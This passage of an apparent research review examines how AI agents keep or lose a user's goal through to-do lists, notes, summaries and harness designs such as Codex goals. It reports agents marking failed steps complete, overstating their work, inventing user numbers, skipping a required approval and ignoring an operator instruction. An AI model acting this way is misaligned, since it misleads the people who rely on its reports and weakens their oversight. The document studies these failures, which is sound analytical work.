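*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models trust text more when it appears to be their own. Ten models rated how correct or how risky an action was, with the same action shown either in a user's message in a new conversation or as part of the model's own earlier turn. The models generally judged the action more favourably in their own turn, especially when they had actually produced it. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure code patch.

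The bias raised the ratings of incorrect code more than those of correct code, which made the ratings worse at distinguishing the two. In a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated code it had written earlier in the same turn, and to 92% when it rated the code in a later turn. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

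The bias depended mainly on where the text appeared in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect by itself. A to-do list that an agent writes through a tool stays in the agent's own turns, while a plan file that it reads back from disk arrives as a tool result. If the bias extends to statements of a goal, agents should be less critical of the list than of the file, and a heading such as "your notes" should change little. However, Khullar and colleagues tested judgements of actions, and an agent may treat a goal differently from a piece of code.

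None of these experiments directly tests whether an agent follows the user's original instruction or its own restatement when it can see both and they differ. In the test with the edited system prompt, an instruction conflicted with the agent's own history, but that history contained trades rather than a list. In the handover experiments, the acting agent never saw the full original. Either design would need only small changes to make the direct comparison. Researchers could let an agent write its list, alter one condition in it, and leave the user's request in place. They could then repeat the run with the same altered list in a user message to see whether it matters who appears to have written it.

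## Reports from the makers of deployed agents

Companies that sell agents see them do far more real work than any experiment covers, for users who interrupt, complain and change their minds. Several have described how to-do lists worked in their products and why they later changed or removed the lists. They publish few numbers, but some have observed the same feature across several generations of models.

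### Manus moves its plan out of the file

In July 2025, Ji claimed that rewriting Manus's todo.md file throughout a task reduced "goal misalignment". Ji reported no comparison with tasks run without the file, though Manus already had millions of users and could have made one.

By December, Manus had changed its method. In a webinar, Ji said constantly rewriting the file had wasted about 30% of tokens in earlier versions. This is plausible because an agent usually writes only a short tool call at each step, so a list of a few hundred tokens can make up much of its output. Manus now uses a separate planning agent that returns a structured plan, and the harness inserts the plan only when the main agent needs it.

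The new design rewrites the goal less often. But the main agent states the goal in its own words when it calls the planner, so a condition it leaves out may be missing from the whole plan.

Ji objected to the file's cost, so we can't tell from the change whether the file had kept the agent on its task. Manus had also rewritten its harness five times, and Ji said the company's biggest recent gains came from removing components. After so many changes, even Manus might struggle to say what the to-do file had contributed.

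### Claude Code's reminders

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code is more informative because its to-do list first failed to stop the model from forgetting and later seemed to limit it. According to *Seeing Like an Agent* (Shihipar, 2026), the Claude Code team included the TodoWrite tool at launch because the model needed a list to stay on track. The model still often forgot what it had to do, so the team had the harness insert a reminder of its goal every five turns.

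As models improved, these reminders led the model to treat the list as something it had to stick to, even when it had realized it needed to change course. The team replaced TodoWrite with the Task tools, a change that *Task lists as instruction mirrors* dates to January 2026. Several agents can share these tasks, one task can depend on another, and the model can change or delete them.

However, the model could already change its list with TodoWrite, since each call replaced the whole list. So the reminders probably caused more of the rigidity than the tool did, and the new tool may not be what fixed it. The team also switched because Opus 4.5 had become much better at handing work to other agents, and those agents needed a way to coordinate.

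Shihipar gives no figures for how often the model forgot its goal or followed an outdated list. The article first describes the messages as reminders of the goal, and later as reminders of the to-do list. If the harness repeated the agent's list, the model's rigidity is evidence against reminding an agent of its own restatement of the goal, but repeating the user's original request might not have the same effect.

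Shihipar describes a model that kept to steps that no longer suited the work. This also isn't quite entrenchment, because the model wasn't necessarily following a distorted version of the user's request. An agent that is reluctant to change an outdated step may be just as reluctant to correct a line that leaves out one of the user's conditions, but nobody on the team reports checking this.

A controlled study found that reminders at the same interval helped. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent with four models. The agent's designers had written a plan in which the model finds the relevant code, writes a test that reproduces the bug, fixes the bug and checks the fix. All four models fixed more bugs when the harness repeated this plan every five steps. The models were GPT-5 mini and three open models, all weaker than Opus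 4.5, so this result doesn't contradict Shihipar's. Only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely with the reminders, so the other three must have benefited in a way that the researchers' measure of compliance doesn't capture.

The same experiment also tested a plan that left out writing tests to reproduce the bug. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote these tests less consistently with that plan than with no plan, and they fixed notably fewer bugs. The incomplete plan seems to have discouraged the models from taking a useful step. Similarly, an agent whose to-do list doesn't mention asking the bookshop owner might be less likely to ask than if it had no list. But the plan in the experiment came from the developer's instructions, so the models had some reason to treat the omission as deliberate.

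Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than none, based partly on DeepSeek-R1's very poor results with the shortened plan. But in 349 of its 497 runs, the model produced tool calls that the harness couldn't read, which has little to do with the quality of the plan.

Anthropic has since found that its newest models can also follow the developer's own instructions too closely. In Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Shihipar says the team cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for Opus 4.8 and Fable because the old prompt constrained them too much. Older models still receive the full prompt. Cat Wu, also on the team, gives the example of an instruction to always verify user interface changes, which makes sense for a redesign but not for a quick change to one piece of text.

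OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6, with figures that Willison quotes. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and reduced total token use by 41 to 66%. OpenAI recommends removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions, so repetition may have caused only part of the difference. The results may also be weak evidence against recitation in to-do lists, because a system prompt contains general rules, many of which don't apply to the task at hand, while a to-do list is about that task.

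### A list for the user to watch

Ona, which makes an agent for software engineers, changed its to-do tool in the opposite direction from Claude Code. *Tackling Agent Reliability* (Schubart, 2026) describes replacing seven tools for adding, completing and labelling items with one that rewrites the whole list. The model no longer has to choose between seven tools, and the user interface no longer has to reconstruct the list from a series of small changes. Ona's agent now repeats the wording of every item whenever it updates one, which Claude Code's agent no longer has to do. Neither company reports whether its change affected how well the agent remembered its goal.

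According to Schubart, models no longer strictly need a to-do list to stay on track. Ona keeps the list partly to make the agent's work easier to follow. Each tool call and message belongs to an item on the list, and users see them only if they expand the item.

Yet Schubart also writes that agents drift from their instructions over long tasks, however clear the instructions are. Ona's harness regularly inserts reminders, hidden from the user, of the remaining work. It rejects incorrect uses of the to-do tool, with instructions for correcting them. After a user interrupts, it prompts the agent to consider the new request and update the list. These measures are meant to keep the agent's work and its list consistent, but most of the problems Schubart fixed were in how results reached the user after the agent had done the work.

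Ona's agent was supposed to use a special tool to ask questions, but it sometimes asked them in ordinary text, which the interface then hid inside the current to-do item. With this interface, the bookshop owner might never have seen a question about the 14 prices, even if the agent had remembered the 10% rule and stopped to ask. Ona now alerts the user when the agent appears to be waiting for an answer.

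A visible list can also help a user notice that the agent has misunderstood. *Task lists as instruction mirrors* recommends comparing the list with the request and treating missing or extra steps as a sign that the agent has understood the instructions differently. This works better for a missing step than for a weakened one such as "Flag rises over 10%", which looks right unless the owner reads it carefully.

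*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose to-do list starts with wording the user has already seen. When the user approves a plan, the software copies the plan's steps into the list. It shows the agent unfinished items before finished ones to direct the model's attention to the remaining work. The agent can still replace the whole list later, and the list may omit a condition that isn't part of any step.

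The makers of Amp, another coding agent, removed its to-do feature. Amp's *TODOs Are Done* explains that the list had been very useful for keeping the agent on track, but that with Opus 4.5 the agent could keep track of its work without one. The agent also worked faster, because writing the list had taken time and tokens.

Kagawa, a user of Opus 4.5, complains in *Taming Opus 4.5's Efficiency* that when asked to follow a five-step process, the model would skip the middle steps and deliver only the final result. Kagawa used TodoWrite to keep it to the process. This is one user's experience, and it doesn't have to conflict with Amp's, because a model may reliably finish its work without a list and still fail to follow instructions about how to do it.

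These reports match Fan and colleagues' ablation mainly in finding that stronger models gain less from a to-do list. The agreement is useful because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. The companies changed their models and harnesses at the same time, whereas Fan and colleagues changed only the planning. But Fan and colleagues used standard test problems, and the companies saw a much wider range of work.

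The ablations don't provide a similar check on Claude Code's rigidity, because they measured success, cost and run length. An agent that followed an outdated list would have shown up in those results only as another failure or a longer run. The closest evidence is Ding and colleagues' finding that a navigation agent gained less from its list when it couldn't backtrack.

### Notes that nobody asked for

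Some models write notes without being told to. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported unexpected behaviour when it began using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to Kellogg's summary in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), Cognition rebuilt Devin because of two habits. The model tracked how much of its context window it had used and summarized aggressively near the end, and it wrote its thoughts and observations to files.

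Cognition considered letting these notes replace part of Devin's memory system, but found them too incomplete. The model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and Devin performed worse when it relied on the notes alone. Of all the reports from makers, this one comes closest to showing a restatement replacing the user's request in a real product, but Cognition doesn't report how often this happened. It announced that the rebuilt Devin was twice as fast and scored 12% better on its internal tests, but those figures combine the effects of a new model and a new harness.

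The same model's notes could also help. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a folder for saving notes raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, from 60.4% to 67.2%. Anthropic made the notes optional, while Cognition tried to rely on them without another memory system. Research questions are also usually much shorter than software requests, so they contain fewer conditions that the notes could omit.

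Anthropic found that newer models did better when they had to continue from their own summaries, a process called compaction. On BrowseComp, a research test, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how much compaction the harness allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Better summaries may explain some of the improvement, but newer models are also better at research. The scores don't show whether a summary would preserve an instruction such as "ask before changing a price."

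Sonnet 4.5 tended to end long tasks too early when its context was nearly full, so Anthropic had the harness clear the context. Like the reminders in Claude Code, these resets became unnecessary within months. Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, so they were "dead weight" and Anthropic had to remove them.

### How makers judge their own changes

Some of these articles are advertisements. Hou (2025), in *How we solved the "AI agent black box" problem with typed tasks*, claims that the structure of Augment Code's task list prevents drift. Hou also says that structured tasks make completion rates measurable, but gives no measurements and invites readers to sign up. Hou does mention as a disadvantage that users can't depart from the fixed sequence of task states.

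A company's report that its own feature got in the way deserves somewhat more trust, since the company has less to gain from inventing it. But Anthropic sells its models, so it still benefits from saying they no longer need so much help. Amp's decision to remove the to-do list is slightly better evidence because Amp didn't make Opus 4.5, although a faster product is also a selling point.

Makers have better information than they publish, but it doesn't always show how agents restate their goals. Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team isn't fully confident that a change to the system prompt improves the results. The team first tests whether the model fixes bugs and passes all the tests when it has a complete definition of the task. It then adds tests for behaviour that users complain about, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. That failure is easier for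 users to notice than a condition the agent has weakened while restating its goal, so a weakened condition is less likely to lead to a complaint and then a test.

Cognition relies heavily on its engineers' judgement. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional piece, Cognition's Alberti says the company has seen models do very well on a benchmark and then fail in actual use. Its engineers therefore try each new model for a day of real work. They might well notice problems that a benchmark misses, but they can't easily tell whether a model would have done better with a different to-do list.

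### What session logs record

Researchers can check some of this independently using public logs of real sessions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents, 83% of which used Claude Code. The agents used the Task tools in 1,211 sessions, about a fifth of the total. In other sessions, they often stated plans in ordinary text.

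The agents' task lists had little in common with the plans they wrote in ordinary text. In 535 sessions that contained both, their agreement averaged 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents typically wrote the task list early and divided the work roughly as the user had described it. They usually wrote the plans in ordinary text later, after reading some code, and those plans covered the next few steps. Reciting the task list therefore keeps the broad request in view, but the agent may be working from a different, more detailed plan.

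On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. This figure is rough. The researchers sorted all actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so if an agent planned to run the tests, running any command counted as carrying out that step. This would hide some abandoned steps. The figure could also be too high, because a language model extracted the plans from the agents' text, and about 19% of the steps in a checked sample weren't in that text.

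Developers were no more likely to later change or remove an agent's code when the agent had departed further from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take this to mean that leaving the plan was usually normal adaptation. That interpretation fits Shihipar's view that a good agent needs to be free to change its to-do list. However, developers edit code for many reasons, and they can't correct an agent's failure to follow an instruction if they haven't noticed it.

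Users' requests also change during a session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 11,579 sessions, in which developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and instead refined it as they went. A list written after the first message will soon be out of date in such a session, and an agent that sticks to it will miss the later instructions. Most controlled experiments give the complete request at the start, so they can't detect this problem.

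An abandoned plan can still affect an agent's final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when agents followed their plans exactly, their reports tended to match the log of actions better than the plan. The further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of about 0.55. That figure may be inflated, because a log with few kinds of action will look different from both the plan and the report, but the correlation remained strong after the researchers controlled for length. An agent that starts a later session from such a report may assume that steps were completed when they were only planned.

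The logs don't directly show how often agents tick off unfinished items, but several studies have examined whether agents declare work finished too soon. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, 52% of the time agents reported a failed step as complete without mentioning a problem. The rate was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 82% for Grok 4.7. The two Claude models reported gaps more often than the others, but they also stopped with time left. A newer model may therefore need fewer reminders and still be unreliable at judging whether an item is complete.

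Asking agents for progress reports doesn't necessarily keep them from stopping too early. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents performed worse when they had to estimate their percentage of progress during a run. Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by never declaring the work finished. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), in which agents build whole software projects, counts these cases separately from those where agents declare the work finished within 100 turns. A to-do list might help with both problems, since planning lengthened some of Fan and colleagues' shortest runs and shortened the longest.

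Some false claims of completion closely resemble the bookshop case. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 misleading claims, or 69.3% of the total, overstated what the agent had achieved. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch of the code to the server and reported that it was done. But the user's pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project) was tracking a different branch in another copy of the project, so it still didn't contain the changes. A to-do item such as "push the branch" would have been complete anyway.

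## Long games and simulations in which agents depend on their own notes

A long video game can take an agent weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, needed about 106,000 steps to finish Pokémon Blue, in which the player travels from town to town training creatures to fight. No context window holds that much play, so the agent soon has to rely mainly on goals, summaries and notes for information about what it has done. People watching a game can usually tell whether a note is true, which makes games better evidence in this respect than real software work.

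### Three faults that look alike

An agent that works hard on the wrong thing may have any of three faults in its notes: a false fact, an outdated subgoal or a changed goal. The bookshop agent's notes contain a false fact if they record the supplier's prices as including tax when they exclude it. An outdated subgoal is a step that once served the owner's request but no longer does, such as converting the book numbers after the supplier has sent a corrected file. The notes contain a changed goal if they list flagging large price rises as a task when the owner told the agent to ask about them.

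Only a changed goal replaces what the user asked for, and the agent can detect the change by rereading the owner's instruction. To find a mistake about tax, the agent has to check the supplier's file. Repeating the original instruction near the end of the context could therefore correct a changed goal but not a false fact.

### Gemini and the tea

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Gemini's attempt at Pokémon Blue. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the harness. The system prompt set beating the game as Gemini's goal. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the detailed history, and every 1,000 turns the harness had the summaries compressed again. Gemini also kept primary, secondary and tertiary goals, plus others for things like exploration and contingency plans, and could change them at any time.

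This was enough to sustain long plans. In one run, Gemini lost to an opponent called Misty, spent more than 24 hours training two creatures for a rematch, and won. The harness would have cleared the history many times during the training.

Gemini could pursue a mistaken plan just as persistently. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he requires an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini's training data evidently included information about the remakes. At several points it treated the Tea as necessary and spent many hours trying to find it or hand it over.

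Google gives the Tea as an example of a fixation that arises partly from the way the agent sets goals. In the worst cases, false information about the game got into several parts of the context, including the goals and the summary. Google calls this context poisoning, a term that here refers to the agent's own mistakes, not instructions planted by an attacker. Such errors could take a very long time to undo, and until then Gemini pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. It might walk in and out of a house in the hope that a guard would move. Sometimes it deliberately let its whole team faint, because the game would then carry it to the nearest healing centre, at the cost of half its money.

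The subgoal was impossible because it relied on a false fact, that the Tea existed. Gemini was still trying to beat the game, and it did have to get past the guard, so a reminder of the original goal would not have helped. Rereading the subgoal may have reinforced the mistake by repeating that the Tea existed, but Google didn't test this by running the agent without its goals list. The mistake came from training, so Gemini could have made it again even with a clean context.

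The harness had a safeguard, but it was poorly suited to this error. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini criticized the first one's play and suggested what to do next. According to the developer's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), those suggestions came from Gemini's training data and were often wrong. The critic also received the same context as the player. If both drew on training data about the remake, the critic was more likely to repeat the error about the Tea than to correct it. Google names the critic as another cause of the fixations.

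Gemini finished its first run after about 813 hours and a second one after 406.5. For the second, the developer told it to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about events and the locations of items. Google reports that this seems to have prevented several false beliefs, though it may also have kept Gemini from using some useful knowledge. The instruction can't fully account for the shorter time, because the second run also used a later version of the model and a finished harness, whereas the developer was still building the harness during the first.

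Keeping more of the history rather than summarizing it also had a drawback, because Gemini tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. Google calls this observation anecdotal, but it fits Ji's warning that models imitate patterns in their context.

### What later players did with their notes

Anthropic's Claude models have played Pokémon Red in a simpler harness, where they rely more on files they write to remember things. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, an account by a regular viewer of the stream, reports that Opus 4.5 used its notes much more than earlier Claude models, which took notes diligently but seldom read them. Opus 4.5 could follow a route it had written down, which made it faster but also more vulnerable to its own errors. One false assumption in a note could "crater progress for days".

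It is hard to tell whether the notes caused two of Opus 4.5's longest delays in Pokemon. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, the model spent 112,000 steps in a mansion full of switches and barriers. It constantly made mistakes and wrote them down, so its notes contained false facts, but it also couldn't work out which switch moved which barrier. Earlier, it had spent just over 50,000 steps in an office building because it thought items on the ground were worthless, and one of them was the key it needed. It often failed to see such items at all, and it may have made the same misjudgement each time without reading it in a note.

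A change of scene or new evidence sometimes ended these delays. Opus 4.5 circled one gym for about 8,000 steps looking for a way in, then gave up and did another part of the game. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it almost immediately found the tree it had to cut down. Opus 4.7 could save screenshots as well as notes. It mistook a Pokémon Center for a shop because of its blue roof, but when it saw the real shop, it used a saved screenshot to tell the two buildings apart. A note that said only "shop" would have recorded the mistake without the evidence needed to correct it.

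Good notes could also help an agent recover from a mistake. Opus 4.5 once walked past an item it would need much later to push boulders. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* reports that it eventually realized it had to go back and did so quickly, and *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* credits its stored notes. But agents could lose such information when they rewrote their notes. One viewer recalls that Opus 4.6 wrote down what a floor switch looked like, used the note in later puzzles, and then deleted it while tidying its files.

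Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, though better notes were probably not the main reason. The two previous models had got stuck on boulder puzzles, largely because they couldn't recognize the switches, and Opus 4.7 could. It also gave up on failing approaches sooner, which should protect an agent from outdated subgoals. But it sometimes abandoned puzzles it could have solved. It also made a long detour to get a move that lights up a dark tunnel, although the harness already marked where it could walk, so that subgoal was useless from the start rather than outdated.

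Software can keep some records without the model having to write them down. Gemini's harness stored every map square the agent had explored. GPT-5.1 also had a map that filled in as it explored, and it finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours. The viewer credits the map and good prompts with much of this speed. But the model, game and harness all differed from Gemini's, so comparing the two times doesn't measure how much the map helped.

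By 2026 the best models needed less of this help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 beat Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone. Knowledge from training helped it. *The Brave Wanderer*, by qingze, reports that in a shorter FireRed run, Fable 5 wrote an item's name in its notes 141 turns before the game showed it. Fable 5 happened to be right, unlike Gemini, which had done much the same with the Tea.

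To see how the model played without that knowledge, qingze gave it an unfamiliar fan-made game. In 2,000 turns, Fable 5 made about a third as much progress as it had in FireRed, measured by how long a human would have taken to get as far. It updated its notes almost as often, 66 times compared with 68 in FireRed. On turn 456 it walked past a healing centre. On turn 1,570 it noted that a character was waiting in that centre, and near the end of the run it was still guessing where the building was. It had left the location out of its notes, rather than recording it wrongly. There was only one run of each game, and the fan-made game had harder maps.

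### Simulated companies

Businesses are also useful for testing notes because profit gives every model the same measure of success. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. In most of the experiments it sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, and it can store anything else in a scratchpad, a table of labelled entries or a searchable database. He, Jain and colleagues' *YC-Bench* (2026), a similar test with a startup, reports that every model in *Vending-Bench* fell into loops of failure from which it rarely recovered. Bad notes could cause such loops, but an agent can also get stuck with accurate notes or none.

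In YC-Bench, an agent starts with $200,000 and runs a company for a simulated year, accepting contracts, assigning eight employees and paying their salaries. About a third of the clients are traps. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad, which the harness inserts into the system prompt at every turn. He et al. ran 12 models three times each. Only five made a profit on average, and three of those ended with more than $1 million.

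Four of the models used their notes very differently:

| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies in 3 runs | Scratchpad writes per 100 turns | Use of the scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,270,000 | 0 | 5.6 | Listed bad clients and mostly avoided them |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 | 0.2 | Wrote very little and repeated one routine |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | 4.6 | Wrote sound rules and ignored them |
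| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 | 0.4 | Identified its problems but did not act on them |

He et al. call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. From their published figures, the correlation between a model's rank in scratchpad writes and its rank in final funds is about 0.66. Much of that comes from the three models that ended with the most funds, and among the other nine it is only about 0.33.

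Even the higher figure doesn't show that writing notes made the companies richer. Every run had the scratchpad, so no result shows how Opus 4.6 would have done without it. The top models also inspected more contracts before accepting them and took three to four times as many actions as the bottom three. A more capable model may do all of these things more often. Giving Sonnet 4.6 the notes that Opus 4.6 wrote would better test whether the content of the notes matters.

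The three top models kept lists of clients to avoid, which is a more specific reason to think notes helped. These models accepted trap contracts at a quarter of the rate of the next-best model. But an agent without such a list could still have looked up each client's past successes and failures with a command. Keeping a list also didn't guarantee that a model would follow it, since Opus 4.6 once accepted a contract from a client on its own blacklist.

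Sonnet 4.6's scratchpad listed an outdated balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt. The harness gave the correct balance at the start of every turn, so the agent had both figures in its context. He and colleagues don't establish which figure the agent relied on for its decisions, and the company had other problems, including too many contracts for its staff.

Showing agents more of their history did not keep improving their decisions, so it was not a reliable substitute for notes. He and colleagues tested four models with 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns visible. Three did best with 30 turns and one with 20, and all four did worse with more turns than that. Each setting was run three times, so the exact best number of turns is uncertain.

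Writing notes more often isn't always a good sign either. In Anthropic's comparison of Pokémon players, Sonnet 3.5 recorded what characters said instead of what mattered. qingze reports the comparison's figures in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files, including one of lessons from its failures, and had won three of the game's badges.

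Comparing the same model with and without a memory gives better evidence that the memory affects performance. When Anthropic did this with the card game Slay the Spire, files that persisted between attempts improved Fable 5's performance three times more than they improved Opus 4.8's. We can't work out the size of either gain from this ratio. GPT-5.4's results in the puzzle experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed that a memory doesn't always help.

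An agent can sometimes work from current data instead of a conclusion stored in its notes. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has agents run a startup for 500 simulated days with access to business databases, and the strongest agents write programs to forecast customer losses and cash. A forecast calculated from current records can still be wrong, but it doesn't have to rely on an old balance from a scratchpad. Most models struggled to reach the end without going bankrupt.

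### Notes that other agents read

In AI Digest's AI Village, several agents work in the same environment on goals that the organizers change from time to time. When a goal ends, an agent's notes about it can become outdated. *Improve your memory!* (AI Digest, 2026) reproduces a message from May 25, 2026, in which the organizers told the agents that their YouTube project was over and that they could record this in their memories. An outside instruction like this can keep an agent from pursuing a goal that has ended.

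Their next assignment was to improve those memories. In one day, the agents independently arrived at nearly identical systems with several tiers of files and scripts to check them. They also found that a 7,500-character limit applied only when a memory needed shortening. Their agreement doesn't show that the design works, because similar models may well produce similar designs.

Shared notes can spread one agent's error to others. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents leaving lessons and handoff notes for their future selves, and quotes GPT-5.4 warning that a stale record "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later". The quote describes a plausible danger but doesn't measure it. An agent can also make false statements without relying on a false note. In AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, an agent invented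 user numbers for an email, and its written reasoning mentioned only wanting to show growth.

### Whether the final goal changed

These cases give good evidence of false facts in agents' notes, but none clearly shows an agent replacing its final goal with its own version. That was unlikely to happen, since the goal of beating Pokémon takes only a few words to state and the YC-Bench prompt asks the agent to maximize funds and prestige while avoiding bankruptcy. Both goals also stay in the system prompt, where summaries can't change them, and neither includes a condition like the bookshop owner's request to be asked first.

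During its first Pokémon run, Gemini got lost in a maze. The developer told it to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but Gemini left. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* describes this as a refusal. Gemini may have put its own goal ahead of the instruction, or its summary may have omitted the instruction. Its goals and summary from just before it left could help show which happened.

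In YC-Bench, two agents wrote notes that directly conflicted with an instruction about how to work, though not with the goal itself. The system prompt told agents to run several contracts at once when possible, but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each wrote themselves a rule to take one at a time. Sonnet accepted four on the next turn and averaged about seven. Opus stayed closer to its rule, averaging two, and served the final goal better by earning far more. He and colleagues treat Sonnet's behaviour as a failure to follow its own rule, but Sonnet was also doing what the prompt said. The bookshop owner's 10% rule is different, because the owner wants to make that decision even if the agent could choose profitable prices alone.

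## Designs that keep the original instruction unchanged

In some coding agents, the harness now stores the user's request apart from the agent's plan and limits who can change it. This protects the request much as the system prompt protected the final goals in the games and simulated companies. How much this helps depends on who wrote the stored text, and several of these products let a model write it.

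### Codex goals

OpenAI added goals to its coding agent, Codex, as an experimental feature on April 30, 2026, and, according to gihyo.jp (2026), made them generally available on May 21. The user types /goal and an objective. Codex then keeps starting new turns until it judges the objective complete, gets stuck or uses up its token budget.

Codex's source code is public, and several developers have described how it handles goals. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) explains that the harness stores the wording of one goal per conversation in a database, along with its status, its budget, and the tokens and time spent on it. When a turn ends, the harness checks whether the goal is still active. *Codex Source Dive (II)* (luna-shi) notes that a waiting message from the user takes priority. If there is none, the harness recites the goal to the agent, using the stored wording rather than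 the agent's latest version. It adds this to the end of the context in a hidden message, with instructions for continuing. An analysis on the Chinese developer site CSDN reproduces those instructions, which tell the model to keep the full objective intact and not to redefine success as something smaller or easier.

The model has one tool for reading the goal, one for creating a goal and one that can only mark it complete or blocked. It can't create a goal when the conversation already has one, so it can't swap the user's objective for its own. Only the user can replace or clear the goal, and only the user or the harness can pause or resume it. In the April version, reopening a conversation reactivated a paused goal. *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that later versions leave it paused until the user resumes it.

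The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Prompting* documentation describes the goal text as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, and lists controls for pausing, resuming, editing and clearing the goal.

The agent can still write a plan and change it at any time. CSDN found no stored sub-tasks in the code and sees this as a trade-off, because an early mistake in breaking down the work can't permanently distort the goal, but the model has to work out what remains at each continuation. According to a release guide by Vaughan (2026), however, version 0.133 saves sub-tasks and their status alongside the objective. If that is right, an early mistake could last longer.

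### The check before completion

The continuation instructions tell the model to assume that a goal is unfinished before reporting it as complete. The model must derive concrete requirements from the objective and any files or user instructions it refers to, then find direct evidence for each requirement, such as the current files or test results. A passing test counts only if it covers the requirement, and the model must treat the goal as unfinished if the evidence is uncertain. Because the check starts from the objective, an agent that followed these instructions could notice a condition missing from its plan.

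However, the model that did the work also checks it, and the harness records the status without verifying it. The rule for reporting a goal as blocked also appears to be unenforced. It requires the same obstacle to recur for three turns in a row, but according to CSDN nothing in the database counts the turns. Letting models check their own work is a concern because models in the self-attribution experiments judged their earlier work too favourably.

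An agent can also neglect part of its objective when the harness returns the exact text at every continuation. In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes using Codex goals on open-source software. When one goal included both finding bugs and achieving high test coverage, Codex did one far better than the other. While auditing the compression library zlib, it kept going back to the same part of the code. Trail of Bits now gives each agent a single outcome to pursue. It reports no counts. Forgetting is unlikely to explain these problems if the harness kept restoring the whole text.

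### A goal lost in the middle of a turn

Codex inserts the objective when a continuation turn begins, but one turn can include many tool calls, and compaction can happen partway through. Vaughan lists a fault in which the continuation instructions disappeared during such a compaction. According to CSDN, when Codex compacts a conversation on the user's machine, it keeps up to about 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages and summarizes the rest. The continuation instructions are in a hidden message that the user didn't write, which may be why they were lost. The database still held the objective, but the agent had only the summary until the turn ended.

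A user who reported the fault in April 2026 described how it ended runs too early. Compaction would happen while the agent was running the last tests on one small part of the job. The summary described that part as almost done, so the agent finished the tests and marked the whole goal as complete. The user changed Codex to reinsert the instructions after such a compaction and reported far fewer early endings, but gave no figures. The instructions take up only 462 tokens plus the objective, so restoring them adds little to the context.

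It is unclear whether the fault still exists. That bug report was closed on May 11, but Vaughan still listed the problem in July, citing an article from May. *Prompting* describes compaction as summarizing relevant information and discarding less relevant details, and makes no exception for goals.

Later complaints may have other causes. The user who wrote *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction* asks whether Codex keeps an unchangeable objective outside the conversation, and may not have set a goal. *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports fragile goals with a fast model, but the work depended on the agent remembering what it had already validated, which is separate from the objective. Another user had set a goal that required approval after each stage. After a compaction, Codex confused the previous stage's approval request with the current one and continued without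 approval. A stored objective can preserve the instruction to ask for approval without preserving a correct record of what the user has approved.

### Anthropic's feature list

The harness that Anthropic described in November 2025 protects a list of requirements instead of a single objective. The first agent, called the initializer, writes the list before any coding starts. For a clone of claude.ai, it listed over 200 features, according to ZenML. Each entry has a category, a description, steps for testing it and a field called "passes", which starts as false. One entry in Anthropic's example requires the "new chat" button to create a fresh conversation.

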